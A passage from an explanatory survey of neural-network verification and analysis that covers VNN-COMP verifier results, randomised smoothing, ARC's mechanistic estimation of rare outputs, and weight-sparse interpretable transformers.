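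The reductions behind these bounds remain valid after the refutation, so a fast algorithm for attention would still give a fast algorithm for solving formulas. But fast formula algorithms are no longer thought impossible, so the reductions no longer give a reason to rule out fast attention. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the same situation for problems with changing data. The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention, because the reductions turn attention algorithms into formula solvers, not the reverse.

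Algorithms that handle smaller queries and keys in almost linear time, with tiny errors, are unaffected because they don't rely on the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes to rebuild other lower bounds on a weaker assumption from 1990. This wouldn't restore the argument through orthogonal vectors, which requires that $2^{0.95n}$ steps not be enough to solve the formulas. The new algorithms take fewer steps than that on large enough formulas. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes proofs without any hypothesis as far out of reach for general computers, so it studies the orthogonal vectors problem for circuits of fixed depth.

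## How large a network can be formally verified?

Formally verifying a network means proving that, with its trained weights fixed, it behaves as intended on every input in some region. The region and the required behaviour together form the specification. For an image classifier, the region usually contains all images whose colour values each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and the required behaviour is that the correct class keeps the highest score. A verifier either proves this or finds a counterexample.

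Even a small region contains far too many inputs to try one by one. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can change by up to two steps in either direction on the 0–255 scale, the region contains about $10^{2147}$ possible pictures.

### Logic puzzles inside a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. It is in NP because each ReLU neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons do which, the network is linear, and linear programming can search for a counterexample in polynomial time.

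We can show that the problem is NP-hard by building a network that evaluates a 3-SAT formula. Each input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 stands for a variable. The clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" is true if $s = x_1 + x_2 + (1-x_3)$ is at least 1, so $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-s)$ is 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. The sum of these values equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. To exclude fractional inputs, a second output adds up $\text{ReLU}(x_i) - \text{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$, which is zero only when every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. With $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network needs one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 such networks, which tests whether verifiers give correct answers.

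### Bounding and splitting

The simplest verification method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and upper bound for each neuron in turn. Take $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two neurons are never active together. If we split the input range at $x = 0$, one neuron is zero in each half and interval arithmetic gives the true range.

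Each undecided neuron, one that may be active or inactive within the region, can require another split, so $k$ of them can produce up to $2^k$ cases. The networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons and so could require up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

Linear bound propagation avoids many of these splits by keeping track of how neurons depend on the input. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies below the line $(x+1)/2$ and above the line $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If we add the upper lines for both neurons, $x$ cancels:

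$$\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

This is the exact maximum, found without a split. The lower bound depends on the slopes of the lower lines. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lines sum to $x$, which gives a bound of −1, worse than the interval bound of 0. Equal slopes give exactly 0. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. For a deep network, it works backward from the output, replacing neurons with lines layer by layer until only a linear function of the input remains, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute.

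Lines are still too coarse for some functions. The difference $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x)$ is always zero, but the best upper bound from such lines is 1. A verifier then has to split the region at zero. The difference is $2x - 2x$ for positive $x$ and $0 - 0$ for negative $x$, so the bound is exact in both halves. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound for each part of the region, discards the parts where the bound proves the property, and splits the others again.

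A split on a neuron deep inside the network adds a condition such as $z \ge 0$, where $z$ is that neuron's input. To use the condition, α,β-CROWN adds $\beta z$ to the output for some $\beta \ge 0$. Because $z$ is not negative in this part, the sum is at least as large as the output, so an upper bound on the sum also bounds the output from above. The program picks the $\beta$ that gives the tightest bound. Most of this is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

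### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports the results for seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. All tools ran on rented computers of equal cost, normally with a limit of six hours per benchmark. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and earned nothing if they ran out of time. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100, and the others received a proportional share.

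In 2026 there were 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. The table covers the regular benchmarks and lists the seven tools from 2025 and a newcomer, Vibecheck.

| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Solved 2025 (of 2,699) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Solved 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
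| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems in 2025 and 94% in 2026. These percentages flatter the field a little, because 1,080 of the problems in each year concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the figure for 2025 is 92%. The problems are not a random sample of what engineers would like to prove, either. The participants propose many of the benchmarks themselves and vote on which ones count.

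Verifiers have improved on fixed problems. The 186 ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In both years α,β-CROWN solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. Splitting accounts for much of the success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved only 46% of the regular problems in 2026.

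The tools have also become more alike. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers in the 2022 competition each solved many problems that another could not. In 2025, α,β-CROWN had the best or equal best result on all 16 regular benchmarks once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, uses similar techniques. Two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

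### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers contain faults, so the proofs they report can be wrong. One benchmark in 2025 consisted of 50 false properties, each with a well-hidden counterexample. CORA nevertheless reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples.

Rounding is another problem. The theory treats a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check. For now, the results are more reliable where several tools agree.

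### Size in parameters and size in inputs

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Large language models can have over a thousand times as many. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties for VGG16 and refuted the other. But each property concerns small changes to a single photograph, and some allow only one pixel to change. The competition report doesn't give the size of the changes.

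The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as the results of α,β-CROWN in 2025 show.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators with a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
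| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can handle a large network by cutting the input region into small boxes. With thousands of inputs, it has to split on neurons instead, and success depends on how many neurons remain undecided. A tiny input region leaves few undecided, even in VGG16. The comparison somewhat understates how well verifiers do on the smaller image classifiers, because the benchmark organisers removed images that a simple method could already verify. These results are still improving, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems on the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

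### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also make verification easier by including the bounds in the training loss. This keeps more neurons clearly active or clearly inactive but somewhat reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way and checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

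| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

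Accuracy falls quickly as the region grows. At 8/255 the networks classify only 57% of the unchanged photographs correctly, whereas the small Inception network in the random-label study, trained without any verification requirement, reached 86%.

The first two rows show a conflict between scale and analysis. The wide network is more accurate, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower. It may be no less robust, because the verifier runs out of time on it more than twice as often as on the standard network. If every unfinished case were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

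### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size, because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both are uncertain when the input can vary. Softmax complicates the bounds further. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of layer normalisation. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of the problems with a change of 1/255. These problems exclude the easiest pictures and those with a known attack.

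Work on text mostly verifies a small network attached to a language model. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each test case is the smallest box containing the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box in 433 cases and found counterexamples in the other 647.

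Neither result establishes much about actual sentences, because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may lie outside the box. The proof also takes the language model's output as given. NeuralSAT's developers are working on a method for GPT models, ZonoGPT, but the competition has no benchmark that requires a proof about the text a language model writes. Such a proof would have to cover many tokens, each of which changes the model's next input, and it would need a mathematical definition of an acceptable answer.

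### Randomised smoothing

Weaker guarantees are possible for larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the classifier with a smoothed version. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the most likely class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, then no change to the picture of length less than

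$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has probability $p$, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The proof uses only the shape of the noise, so it holds for any classifier. Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves all its noisy copies by $r$, which in the worst case lowers the probability of the leading class from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. The leading class stays ahead as long as this probability is more than ½, so with $p_B = 1 - p_A$ the safe radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, or about 1.16 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$.

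The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so the network can be of any size or type. Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet classifier with about 26 million parameters. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, its certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Their classifier had 305 million parameters and the generator 552 million, and neither needed retraining.

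The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It is also statistical, because we can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

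A radius of 0.5 also covers only small changes to a whole image. It allows one colour value to change by half its range, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change by only a third of one step on a 255-step scale. Covering changes of 2/255 to every value, as for the CIFAR-10 networks above, would require a radius of about 3, where the certified accuracy was 12%.

### Conformal methods

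Conformal methods require even less of the network, but their guarantee is weaker. Suppose we draw 999 random inputs from a region and measure how far each output lies from some reference value. If we draw one more input in the same way, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The 990th smallest of the first 999 distances therefore gives a range around the reference value that contains the new output at least 99% of the time, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure.

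The conformal calculation takes 999 runs of the network, whatever the network's size. NNV and its successor n2v both offer a conformal mode, which NNV's developers say scales better to large networks and inputs. But this mode gives no worst-case guarantee. A conformal range can be valid for randomly chosen inputs even if an attacker could easily find an input whose output falls outside it.

Mixing proofs with probabilistic guarantees is risky. NNV's 2025 results listed 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems as verified, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences of one in a million, 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. NNV's probabilistic methods may have caused these errors. Engineers who can accept occasional errors may prefer to estimate a network's behaviour without proof.

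### Are small regions worth verifying?

Critics object that nobody needs to know whether a classifier tolerates a change of 2/255 to one photograph. A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians in rain, at night and from behind, and images of these scenes differ from one another by more than 2/255. In one competition benchmark, the region to be verified covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

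One reply to the critics is that robustness to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. If a classifier fails on slightly altered versions of a photograph, it can't satisfy any broader specification that includes those same images. Certified accuracy also goes beyond single photographs, since it estimates how often a new picture from the same source will be both correctly classified and provably safe from small changes. But it doesn't cover pictures from other sources, which are what the critics worry about.

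Verifiers can also prove broader properties when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The specifications for ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots, cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and 47 of the 186 properties turned out to be false. The cersyve benchmark goes further by requiring a safety condition to hold in every state of a controlled system. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of the benchmark's problems, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

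A related competition covers how controllers behave over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise control problem in which the car in front suddenly brakes, and the verifier has to show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. This property is close to what a passenger cares about. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and receives speeds and distances instead of a camera image. The proof also depends on equations for how the cars move, an assumption that verification of ordinary software often doesn't need.

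For images, researchers have tried to verify broader regions of inputs by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, the generator draws a road scene from five numbers, and the network has to estimate one of them, the distance to the car ahead. A small range of these five numbers can then represent changes to every pixel. However, the guarantee covers only scenes the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that these include every scene a real camera might record.

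## Can a network's average behaviour be computed from its weights?

Formal verification covers the worst input in a region. An average is often more useful, such as a network's accuracy over all inputs or the probability that it does something dangerous. Developers usually estimate averages by running the network on many randomly sampled inputs and averaging the results. But halving the error takes four times as many samples, and an event with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a million samples. The weights and the distribution of inputs determine the average, so in principle we could calculate it without running the network.

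### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. They trained 151 networks, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all of the about 17 million possible inputs, but this takes around 140 trillion operations.

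To shorten the proof, researchers worked out how the networks do the task. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and the network copies whatever it attends to most. The more of this knowledge a proof used, the shorter it became, but the weaker its guarantee.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
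| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, which introduce errors. Errors with random signs largely cancel, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. In one case, approximating several matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

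*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs automatically. The method uses a crosscoder, which breaks down the activity in many layers of a network into one shared set of features. In experiments on small language models, the bounds were informative for single layers but not for a whole model.

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst-case assumption with an estimate of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this its main strategy.

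### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to estimate how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so that developers can train the model to make this less likely. Its researchers deduce the estimate from the structure of the network, as in a proof. But if they know of no reason for two quantities to be related, they assume the quantities are independent instead of allowing for the worst case.

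ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ draws to see one, which takes 32 years at a billion draws per second. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million draws. But if the analysis is wrong and the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

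ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that we try. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate changes only to account for the 100 known outputs, so it stays close to 0 until somebody gives a reason why the other outputs should also be 1.

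The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always be as good as sampling. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator $G$ that works for any weights $\theta$, provided it has a suitable explanation $\pi$ of the network, which can be about as long as the weights. Using $\pi$, $G$ must predict the average output as accurately as $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples would, in about the same computing time. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, because only the estimator has to use it.

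In this form the conjecture is trivial, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC therefore gives the network $M$ two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The explanation must be complete before anyone draws $c$ at random, and the estimator then has to predict the average over $x$ for that particular $c$. With contexts of 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ different averages, far too many to list. The condition on the error is

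$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $\mathrm{Var}$ a variance. The right-hand side is the squared error we would expect from $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

The conjecture is only that estimators can match sampling, because some averages have no explanation. For example, a program's output may depend on only ten bits of its input and be 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases for no particular reason. An estimator can use the fact that the other bits don't matter, but it still has to try the cases one by one. If it has time for only half of them, it does slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains in trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

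### How cumulant propagation works

ARC has made the most progress with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of one such network to calculate its average output when the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer. It describes this distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The version that stops at the second order has four steps:

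1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights $W$. This turns the means $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and the table of covariances $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$.
3. Apply the non-linear function. Treat each neuron's input as a bell curve and calculate the mean and variance of its output. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance by the average slope of the function at both neurons.
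4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, apply the output weights and return the resulting means.

We can test this on the tiny network $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$. After the first ReLU, each neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. The estimate is too high because both inputs are negative a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero more often than a bell curve allows. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, and such sums are much closer to a bell curve.

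Higher cumulants correct most of the remaining error. If the method tracks them up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. But a full table of order $K$ has $n^K$ entries. At width 256, the second-order table has 65,536 entries and the fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues found a way to build the tables of third and higher order from smaller ones, which cuts the running time by a factor of about $n$.

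ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but the early version was not accurate enough. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are much larger than the others and have to be handled separately. When Wu and colleagues skipped this step, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

### Results for random networks

For networks of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach the same error, because it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs and each run uses $n^2$ weights per layer. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a target error $\varepsilon^2$ of at most about $1/n^2$. It bounds the error averaged over random weights, so the bound may not hold for a particular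 network.

The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

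Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, with about as many operations as 5,695 samples take. That many samples are useless for estimating events much rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for events 100 times rarer than that (about one in 570,000), but it was no better than guessing zero for events nearly 10,000 times rarer. Some of the gain doesn't require analysing the weights. A hybrid that measured the first three cumulants from samples and extrapolated from them also beat plain sampling, though it was less accurate than cumulant propagation.

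Depth is the main weakness for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, so doubling the depth would multiply it by eight when $K = 3$. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The savings are also in arithmetic operations, and the algorithms often run slower than sampling because a small share of the operations runs in inefficient code. ARC has since invited others to improve the estimates in a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

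### Why trained networks are harder

In a random network, low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important. Suppose two neurons each equal 1 or −1 independently with equal probability, and a third always equals their product. Each pair is uncorrelated, so a method that stops at second order treats all three as independent and estimates that they all equal 1 an eighth of the time, when they actually do so a quarter of the time. Tracking third-order cumulants would capture this dependence, but a trained network may contain dependences among many more neurons, and no computer can track every combination.

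ARC has therefore studied very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of which are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC tried to calculate the accuracy of three of these from their weights.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much cheaper than sampling |
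| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network in effect compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, where the coefficients depend on which of six regions the two numbers fall into. It's always right in four regions, but in the other two the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about one input in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating the rate by sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

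Checking regions one by one is infeasible for the network with 432 parameters. ARC found that one of its neurons stores approximately the largest number so far, and that others store the largest number with one position left out. These findings were enough to design a larger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But 11 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons remain mostly unexplained, and the approximation errors for the others are hard to control. Knowing how to solve the task better than the network does was not enough to predict the network's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate that matches sampling on this network.

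Results for small language models also favour sampling so far. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments by ARC on transformers with one to four layers. ARC tried to estimate how often a model's top choice is a particular rare token, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method based on internals split the model's last hidden layer into two parts, treated them as independent and recombined them to get many more cases. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for the bias.

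### The proposed next step

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because all training starts from random weights. For the inductive step, ARC needs an algorithm that updates an explanation of the network after every step of gradient descent, so that it always indicates which higher-order cumulants matter. The explanation might describe a structured distribution from which the current weights look like a random draw. If building it took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC would accept.

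ARC has a further reason to follow training from the start. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of ARC's researchers, argues that recording structure as it forms could avoid the problem.

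The theory also assumes that inputs follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but the questions people ask a chatbot follow no known formula. The post suggests learning the distribution from examples, then calculating how the network behaves on it. This still involves sampling the world, but the post considers that safe because the world, unlike a trained network, has not been optimised to look good to the network's developers. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

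### Doubts about the approach

The matching sampling principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement, because nobody has defined "mechanistic". Hilton said that ARC's researchers can classify most cases confidently but can't give a definition that others could apply. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure matters, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

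At Hilton's talk, a listener objected that real threats would involve long interactions rather than one input that triggers one bad output. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover whole conversations and any programs the model runs, and called this "scarily ambitious". Another listener asked how developers would find inputs that might trigger a catastrophe. Hilton suggested randomising the details they are unsure of, so that at least some inputs would convince the model. Developers would still need a formal definition of a catastrophe.

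In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its strategy as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of this below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

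## Can a model be built for analysis and still be capable?

ARC tries to analyse trained networks as they are, and even a network with 432 parameters is too hard to analyse this way. Other researchers change the network or its training so that people can understand the resulting model. Probabilistic circuits are an extreme case, since they allow only operations that keep exact answers quick to compute. Milder constraints let a neural network keep more of its ability but guarantee less.

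### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and seems to take part in many unrelated computations. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which nearly all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

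The models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough to keep.

To measure how easy these models are to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task alone. They gave every node, such as a neuron, a switch, then ran a second round of training to set the switches. This training minimised the task's loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, with each discarded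 node frozen at its average value. They rated a model as more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second neuron's signal as the value. The query at the last token is always positive, so this token attends to the opening mark, ignores the text in between and copies the type of mark. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

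Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the full model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting the full model's behavior is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

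### The price of sparsity

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improved both. More training data also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

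A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, in training and in use. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with its matrix units, which multiply these blocks, but only about 60 trillion without them. Gao and colleagues argue that even special chips couldn't close the gap, because each weight would need its own route through the hardware. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the size limit and the extra computation as open problems.

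Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with learned translations between the two models' internal values at every layer. They then replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, that model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

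### Do the circuits describe the model?

A small circuit that does a task need not do it the way the full network does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories, with 0.5 to 1.3 million non-zero weights. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the results were mixed on the third. But four tests suggested that the pruning method can produce circuits the model doesn't use:

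- **A nonsense task.** Drori looked for a circuit that outputs "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one attention head focused on the person's name. In the pruned model it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the values it kept were close to zero everywhere except at names.
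- **Changed roles.** One node told questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.
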